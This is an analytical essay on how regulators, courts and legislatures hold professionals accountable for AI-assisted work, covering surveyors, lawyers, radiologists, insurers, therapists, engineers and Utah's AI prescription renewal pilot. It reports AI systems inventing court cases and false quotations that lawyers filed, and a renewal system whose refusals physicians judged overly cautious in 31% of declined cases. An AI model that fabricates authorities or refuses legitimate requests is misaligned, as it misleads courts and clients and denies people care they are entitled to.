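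Audit has more specific guidance. McArdle and Benz report that the FRC covered documentation for an illustrative AI audit tool in June 2025. They report that in March 2026 it issued guidance on generative AI and on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. According to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*, the FRC described the March guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

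The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), which barristers in England and Wales have had since 18 May 2026, mostly applies existing rules. Barristers are personally responsible for their work, must use their own judgement, and should not incorporate AI output without independently verifying it. They must also keep proper records, which "may include" logs of AI use and prompt histories. A prompt history can't show whether a barrister who asked for cases on a point of law then read them.

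The Bar Standards Board also has a materiality test, but it has a narrower purpose than the surveyors' test. Barristers must tell the client if their use of AI materially affects the nature or scope of the service. They must verify the output and take responsibility for it whether or not the effect is material.

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the ABA's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a small set of contracts might not need to read every contract in a larger set. This resembles the dip sampling that RICS requires, except that the lawyer checks the sample before relying on the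 tool rather than at regular intervals. The opinion does not require lawyers to record their reasons for trusting an output.

American bodies have proposed or approved several changes since then:

- In California, the state's supreme court asked the bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the binding rules. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would have to exercise judgement over both what they enter and what comes out, and verify that the authorities they cite exist. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to establish AI policies. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August.
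- A New York City Bar committee called the same month for a national framework within the model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.
- The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.
- In December, Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported a proposed opinion that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement.

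California's proposals would make the duty to check citations more explicit, but the bar's summary includes no duty to record the check. Florida's proposal would instead keep AI agents from doing some tasks.

| Rules | Who they cover | Main requirements | What could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS standard, in force since March 2026 | RICS members and regulated firms worldwide | Written decisions on material impact, choice of tool and reliability; registers; dip samples; client terms | A missing or incomplete record. Careless reasoning behind a complete record is much harder to prove |
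| ICAEW and six other bodies, January 2026 | Their members doing UK tax work | Review output with scepticism; consider keeping an audit trail | Usually an error in the work. A missing audit trail is weak evidence, because keeping one is only something to consider |
| CCAB draft, June 2026 | Professional accountants | Check output; document judgements and safeguards | Nothing while it remains a draft. If adopted, a missing document would be evidence |
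| Bar Standards Board, May 2026 | Barristers in England and Wales | Verify output independently; keep proper records; tell clients about material use | An invented citation, for example. An unchecked answer that is correct may leave no trace |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | US lawyers, through their state's rules | Understand the tool; check output as the task requires; supervise others | An invented citation or a leaked confidence, if it breaches the state's own rule |

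Anyone can search for a cited case, which makes legal rules on verification easier to enforce, and courts have penalised lawyers who cited cases that did not exist. It is much harder to show that a weak argument built on real cases resulted from a failure to check. Most of a valuer's or tax adviser's judgements contain nothing as easy to check as a citation, so a written record is more useful in those professions.

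### Whether writing reasons changes a decision

RICS's working group argued for written decisions partly because a sign-off puts more onus on the surveyor to be informed and to take part in the process. The group also rejected a suggestion that firms could just attach disclaimers to AI-generated content, saying that all clients should get human judgement. These arguments are reasonable, but the group cited no evidence that written decisions make surveyors better informed or more involved.

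Older research suggests that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgement. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviewed experiments on this kind of accountability. People tended to think more self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who had already committed to an opinion were more likely to look for arguments to support it.

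The surveyors' standard meets part of this description. Valuers know they will have to give reasons, and the reader might be a client, an insurer or a tribunal. But they may see the AI's figure before they have formed a view, and the standard doesn't require them to record an independent figure first. A valuer who has already settled on the AI's figure may use the written decision to defend it.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *Construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates* (2015) reports an experiment in which the accounting researcher Jason Rasso varied the instructions auditors were given for documenting evidence. Auditors told to think about the evidence in broad terms were more sceptical than those told to focus on specifics or given neither instruction. RICS asks for both specific concerns and an overall conclusion, so it is unclear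 whether its form would make people more or less sceptical.

Neither study involved AI assistance, and there is no good evidence yet on whether written reasons improve AI-assisted professional work. The closest attempt is *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026), which proposes a four-step procedure in which an accountant records an independent estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, verifies the evidence and reasoning, and then documents a conclusion. Huang, Xiao and Wang had two people classify 20 invented cases and used synthetic data to check that the software kept its records in order. They acknowledge that they did not test whether accountants reach better conclusions this way.

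Huang and colleagues also explain how their own procedure could fail. Mandatory checks can become a formality. Writing down a first estimate may make it harder for the accountant to give up if it is wrong. Drawing on earlier audit research, they add that an accountant can record a concern without acting on it. Accountants also sometimes distrust AI too much, so a checkpoint could lead them to reject good advice.

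AI can also write the reasons, a problem the older research could not have covered. A valuer could paste RICS's five headings into a chatbot and have a plausible reliability decision within seconds. The standard requires a named surveyor to prepare or supervise the decision, but doesn't expressly forbid using a chatbot to draft it. Even an honest valuer who edits such a draft may be assessing the AI's opinion of its own output.

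A record can be useful even if it has no effect on the person who wrote it. A colleague can compare the stated concerns with the property, and an investigator can ask why the valuer noticed the missing comparables but used the figure anyway. McArdle and Benz expect insurers to ask whether professionals check AI output and keep an audit trail, and think good evidence of supervision may make a firm easier to insure. That gives firms a financial reason to keep records, though perhaps mainly records that make them look careful after a claim.

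### The cost for small firms

RICS's consultation drew 71 respondents. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 61% thought the draft set realistic expectations and 64% said they could adopt it. Many of the critical comments concerned paperwork, particularly for small firms. Some respondents feared that documenting low-risk systems would take time away from high-risk ones. Estimates of the time needed to comply ranged from "at least 21 hours" to 24 months, and the most common answer was three to six months.

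American lawyers have made a similar complaint. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, calls bar guidance on AI generally sound but says it assumes an infrastructure that most practices lack. A large firm can assign the work to a committee, with IT staff to review supplier agreements and a general counsel to draft the policy, while a solo practitioner has to do all of it.

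Much of the work of keeping records is fixed, so firms with fewer cases spend more time on it per case. If setting up the records took 21 hours, a valuer with 50 jobs a year would spend about 25 minutes per job on them in the first year. Spread over 5,000 jobs, the same 21 hours would come to about 15 seconds per job. A large firm would probably need more than 21 hours in total, but not a hundred times as many.

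The working group's main reply was that the duties apply only where AI has a material impact on the service, which it regards as high-risk use. This answers the complaint about trivial uses, but a sole practitioner who asks a chatbot to summarise a lease and relies on the summary in a report must still assess the tool, question the supplier, keep both registers and write the reliability decision. The group rejected lighter duties for less risky tools, arguing that a risk-based approach would be too subjective to regulate effectively. RICS already leaves surveyors to judge whether AI has a material impact, which weakens that argument.

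RICS did make some concessions. The working group promised sample forms and a summary for sole traders, though not a separate standard. It also rejected a proposal for independent audits of AI use because the cost could deter firms from using AI at all. That decision spared small firms a large expense, but without audits, a firm that keeps no records may go unnoticed until a client complains or RICS asks for them.

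## Discipline and liability for unchecked AI work

If a practitioner accepts a wrong AI answer without checking it and someone is harmed, a court or regulator may punish the practitioner, and the person harmed may sue for compensation. Both are meant to prevent further errors by showing other practitioners the consequences of carelessness, so that they check AI answers before signing their work.

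Discipline and liability work only if the practitioner has a duty to check, somebody can detect a failure to do so, the failure can be traced to a named person, and the penalty is large enough to matter. For example, checking the citations in a legal brief might take two hours, worth $600, and the lawyer might see a 5% chance that the brief contains an invented case. If the other side were certain to notice and the fine were $3,000, skipping the check would cost $150 on average. The fine would have to reach $12,000 for checking to pay for itself, and more if the other side might miss the error. A suspension or a lost client could easily cost that much.

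### From *Mata* to the English High Court

Invented citations are the best-documented failure of this kind. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. One of the passenger's lawyers had done the research, and another had signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. American lawyers who sign a federal court filing certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe their claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

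In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to the legal-data company Vaquill, Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court, so the penalty was partly for how they behaved after he began asking questions.

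The case made headlines around the world. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls predicting that the publicity would keep lawyers from making the same mistake, a prediction he now calls naive.

Two years later the English High Court heard two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done that research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it. The court chose not to begin contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but it referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also concluded that guidance alone was not enough and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. The solicitors' regulator repeated the warning about contempt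 in August 2026, according to SC Media UK's *UK legal regulator warns solicitors on AI risks*.

### More cases and heavier penalties

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

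Many of these people were not lawyers, so the threat of losing a licence could not deter them. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill analysed in October, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms.

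The heaviest penalties have grown well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*:

- In Oregon, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* ended with $110,204 in penalties and fees, under orders from December 2025 and March 2026. Vaquill found no larger sum in an American case involving a lawyer.
- In April, the Alabama Supreme Court imposed $17,200 in costs on a lawyer, restricted his filings and referred him to the bar.
- In May, the Georgia Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists the trial judge as well as the prosecutor as having relied on the false material, and the higher court set aside the judge's order.
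- In June, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
- Also in June, a lawyer in Ontario had to pay the provincial regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Courts have also used penalties that end the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case this way and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations. Ending the case may be a strong deterrent, but it can make a client lose because of something the lawyer did.

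Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill counted a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Where the database recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit errors, but it also lowers the expected penalty for making them.

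### Whether the penalties deter anyone

American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by mid-October. This rise does not prove that deterrence has failed, because the number of filings prepared with AI also rose. Nobody knows by how much, but if it grew thirtyfold while the number of cases grew fifteenfold, each of those filings would have become half as likely to contain an invented citation. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the count even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same.

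The recent fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models, which would produce fewer false citations even if nobody had become more careful.

Some of the decline may also be due to a delay in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the same entries as the total, about 940 decisions date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin would then have found about 230 of these decisions after 2025, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

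Individual lawyers can be hard to deter. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. He had probably asked the same AI system to write the apology and submitted it without reading it, so he is unlikely to have weighed the risk of a fine.

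A better test would compare lawyers' error rates before and after one group of courts raised its penalties, with similar courts that kept theirs unchanged as a control. It would need to check a random sample of filings in full, because the database contains only errors that somebody noticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the database's American entries with the roughly 40 million cases filed since 2023 and finds one documented error per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher.

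### Errors that a search cannot find

An invented citation is an unusually easy breach to prove, because checking whether the case exists doesn't require access to the client's file or a judgement about the quality of the argument. Free Law Project, the American charity Hicks writes for, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to check, since a fake case can discredit the whole brief.

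Other errors take more work to find. If a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support, somebody has to read the case to discover the error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said in February that the problem now often consists of false quotations or statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A search for the quoted words would no longer have found anything wrong.

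A missed argument may leave no trace. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch this. The client usually lacks the knowledge to notice, and the opposing lawyer, who can help expose a fake citation, gains by keeping quiet about a missed argument. Even if a regulator investigated, fault could be hard to establish, because a good lawyer might have dropped the same argument deliberately to avoid distracting from a better one.

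The threat of punishment is strongest for errors that software can already catch. It is weakest where the practitioner's own thinking matters most, because most professional judgement is hard to check from outside.

A fall in false citations could also be misleading. An invented case in a filed brief is now good evidence that nobody read the authorities. Courts will lose that evidence as models stop inventing cases or firms run every brief through a citation checker, whether or not lawyers have started reading what they sign.

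### What people are accountable for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students did a simulated flying task with help from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance. Other groups were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a target. One group was not accountable for anything.

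Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the events that the system had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. A law firm that reviews its associates strictly, but mainly on hours and deadlines, may therefore give them no more reason to question the AI.

Professionals may respond differently from students. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

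Both experiments involved cockpit automation in the last century, and participants risked neither their licences nor their savings. The experiments also held participants accountable for their work as a whole, whereas a negligence claim concerns one decision and is brought only after that decision has turned out badly, usually years later.

### How liability can encourage deference

Suppose an AI system flags a possible bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist sees nothing and dismisses the flag. If the radiologist is right, no court will hear about it, but if there was a bleed, the patient's lawyer can show that the AI found it and the radiologist dismissed the finding. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images.

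Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University tested how jurors might judge radiologists' mistakes when AI is involved. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists whose patients were suing them for missing an abnormality. In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

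When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks that people without this information tend to assume AI gets everything right.

The radiologist's procedure also mattered. In a 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it before the flag and again afterwards. A hospital that wants radiologists to form their own opinion first can therefore tell them that doing so may also protect them in court. But nobody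 knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because of the consequences if they are wrong. They can order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if the flag is unconvincing. The patient then faces the worry, and perhaps the discomfort, of further tests, and everyone shares the expense.

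Legal scholars once expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from normal practice, because courts judge doctors against that practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with German adults and physicians. Each participant read about a doctor who gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The dose either followed an AI system's advice or went against it, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

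| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group judged the decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, at both doses, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor chose. German physicians, whose profession supplies the expert witnesses German courts rely on, gave the AI's recommendation even more weight when the dose was unusual.

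These differences are modest, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. The participants also read short written cases alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. But a doctor's fear of being sued may not match the actual risk. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

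Deference can help patients when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, but participants who knew nothing about error rates could not treat a good system differently from a poor one. Courts could reduce this problem by admitting evidence of how often the system is wrong.

### Negligence with AI and without it

In English law, professionals are negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fall below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and so cause foreseeable loss. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, applied these principles to AI harms in a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, concluded that existing law could resolve most disputes about AI. It does not bind courts, but judges have adopted the taskforce's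 earlier statements on other technologies.

Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's view that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". Using an untested system for clients without investigating it first could also be a breach.

They can also be negligent in not using it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples:

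- a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours;
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review;
- a solicitor who does not mention AI-assisted review to a client with a huge number of documents.

None of this makes AI compulsory in general. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026) explains that negligence depends on whether a competent colleague would have used AI in the same circumstances. The answer will change as the tools improve and more of the profession adopts them. A surveyor who works without AI, as the RICS standard now allows, could therefore still face a claim in a few years.

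The two duties can conflict for a radiologist. One requires buying the system because it finds tumours that people miss, and the other requires supervising it and sometimes overruling it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that courts will keep using the *Bolam* test, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who overrules the AI for good, recorded reasons should be able to meet this test even if the AI was right. English judges decide these claims without a jury, after hearing expert evidence, so the American mock-juror results are a poor guide to their decisions. The ratings from German physicians are probably a better guide.

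The law may still make it safer for clinicians to agree with the AI. If a clinician reasonably relied on a good system and its answer was wrong, Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that the clinician was not negligent. If that argument succeeded, the claim would fail and the patient would have to look for someone else to sue.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can end up taking the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over what happened. The title compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the human protects the system's reputation.

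One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But a control room light had misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

An AI system can put a professional in a similar position. Suppose a hospital buys a system to read scans, then doubles the number of reports each radiologist must sign, leaving 30 seconds for each report. The radiologist is licensed and has full authority to change the report, but has no time to form an opinion. If a patient dies, the radiologist is easy to blame because they signed the report. Punishing them would not give the next radiologist any more time, and the hospital could continue the same arrangement with someone else signing.

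Courts sometimes consider how much control a person had. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors.

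Defenders of the present law reply that compensation need not come from the individual. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence. English hospitals also owe patients a duty they cannot delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that this duty probably makes a hospital liable for harm caused by its AI, even if the hospital was not negligent in using it. In the imaginary hospital, the patient's family could sue the institution that set the 30-second limit. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer, under their contract or the law on sharing liability.

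Developers are harder to hold liable. The more a system does without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Keeping a doctor involved may therefore protect the developer as well as the patient. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. The UK's product liability law is also poorly suited to software. Clyde & Co suggests it may cover a scanner with AI built in but not a chatbot. In a UK consultation on healthcare AI, at least 77% of respondents in every group thought the liability rules were insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

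Even if courts divide the compensation fairly, professional discipline still falls mainly on individuals. The GMC can seek to have a doctor struck off, but it has no such power over the hospital that set the workload or the company that built the system. Liability at least gives the hospital a financial reason to care about the workload and the system. If it expects to pay for missed tumours regardless of who signed the report, it may decide that giving radiologists longer than 30 seconds is cheaper.

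## Laws that reserve decisions to licensed people

Courts and disciplinary bodies mostly act after something has gone wrong. A legislature can act earlier by reserving a decision, meaning that only a licensed person may lawfully make it. In prescribing, for example, an AI system may suggest the drug and the dose, but a licensed person still has to decide.

A law that reserves a decision should specify the decision, who may make it, what that person must consider and the penalty for breaking the rule. If it leaves out what the person must consider, they may be able to comply just by signing.

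### Insurance denials in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, usually called SB 1120, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer. It concerns medical necessity, or whether a patient needs the care a doctor has requested. Health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider unnecessary.

Under *California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, an insurer's AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination. They must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances. The state regulator can fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime, according to the California Legislature's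 digest of the bill.

An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that state law already reserved these decisions for competent licensed professionals before SB 1120, which added the explicit limit on AI and the list of things to consider. The list matters because a doctor could satisfy a rule about who signs by signing a denial without opening the file, but it would be much harder for that doctor to claim to have considered the patient's medical history.

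The insurer must also explain the clinical reasons for a denial and give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it. A reviewer who has not read the file will struggle to answer that doctor's questions.

The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can let software approve routine requests and save its doctors' time for the rest. This seems sensible, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave the patient without treatment. The act sets no minimum time for a review and no test of whether one took place, although a statement on the California State Senate's website says it "ensures that the human element will always determine quality medical treatments". The regulator can inspect the AI system and must examine compliance during its periodic surveys of each plan.

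### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further and kept AI out of the conversation between therapist and client. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, only a licensed professional may offer therapy to the public. That professional may not let an AI system:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans unless the professional reviews and approves them;
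- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if this use involves recording or transcribing a session. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), investigates suspected violations, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The ban on AI counselling is fairly easy to enforce because a chat log could show that an AI system counselled a client. The rule on treatment plans is weaker because a therapist can approve a plan without reading it. Psychology regulators elsewhere have the same difficulty. *AI in Psychological Practice*, from the association of North American psychology boards (ASPPB), acknowledges limited consensus on how clinicians should verify AI output and leaves regulators to decide what counts as sufficient review.

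The act also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Someone who can't afford a therapist may talk to a general-purpose chatbot instead, and the law does little to protect them if the chatbot's maker never advertises it as therapy.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers work under an older and in some ways stricter rule. A licensed engineer must put a personal seal on certain drawings before they can go to a client or a building authority. State laws allow this only if the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which they commonly define as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who seals work without having been in responsible charge can lose their licence.

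The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing drawings someone else prepared does not justify an engineer's seal if the engineer had no part in developing the design. If an AI system designed a footbridge, then on the society's view an engineer could not seal the drawings after only checking them, however carefully. The engineer would have needed to direct the work from the start, for example by setting the loads the bridge must carry and choosing between possible structures.

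An engineer who made those choices can compare the finished design with their own reasons for them. Responsible charge therefore comes closer to requiring active judgement than SB 1120 or the Illinois act. But it is hard to prove afterwards who made which choice, and an engineer who typed one detailed prompt might sincerely claim to have directed the design. The test also reduces the time that AI could save.

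### Approval without review

Reserving a decision for licensed people achieves little if they approve whatever the system proposes. The doctors in the Cigna claims process were licensed, but according to ProPublica they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too short to exercise medical judgement on any claim that needed it.

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can decide 96 cases in an eight-hour day, but that leaves no time for breaks, telephone calls or meetings. Six hours of actual reviewing is a more realistic assumption.

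| Time per case | Cases in eight hours | Cases in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 720 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 72 |

If one case in ten is difficult and takes 20 minutes while the others take five, the average rises to 6.5 minutes and the daily limit falls from 72 to 55. Nobody has shown that five minutes is the right figure for insurance claims, and a simple request may need less.

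Reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials for five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. About 100 doctors, each reviewing for six hours every working day, would have needed two months. The medical director who reportedly denied 60,000 claims in one month would have needed more than three years on the same schedule.

A regulator could do this division from an insurer's records, without reopening any files. The result would show when a proper review had been impossible, but a reviewer with plenty of time may still accept wrong answers, as the experiments on automation bias found. Neither SB 1120 nor the Illinois act sets a maximum caseload, and the employer usually decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

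### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor, though the law normally reserves that decision to licensed people. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies with promising AI products. In January 2026 it used this power to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by chatbot. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

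A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each one soon after the system issues it, and in the third, clinicians check only random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company will check only 10% of cases.

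The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had begun. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the trial's list of drugs and become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

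The state refused, mainly on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the trial is meant to find out whether that review can stop.

Fierce Healthcare reports figures from the first five months, which come from Doctronic's own physicians. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate.

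For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician approved about 655 and questioned 65. The second physician sided with the AI on about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician supported. But the second physicians saw only the disagreements, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate above 91% but not lower it. They did not look for dangerous renewals among the 655 that both the AI and the first physician had accepted.

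Automation bias may also have raised the first figure, because the physicians were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. Physicians who check less carefully agree more often, which makes the case for removing them look stronger. The American College of Physicians has warned that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. The state has since started an independent review.

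In the other 28% of cases, the system did not recommend renewal, and physicians thought 31% of those decisions were overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the agreement figures from the first phase will apply only to the earlier version.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, though also no robust evidence of benefits. A fair test would compare the system with how doctors actually renew prescriptions, which may involve little thought.

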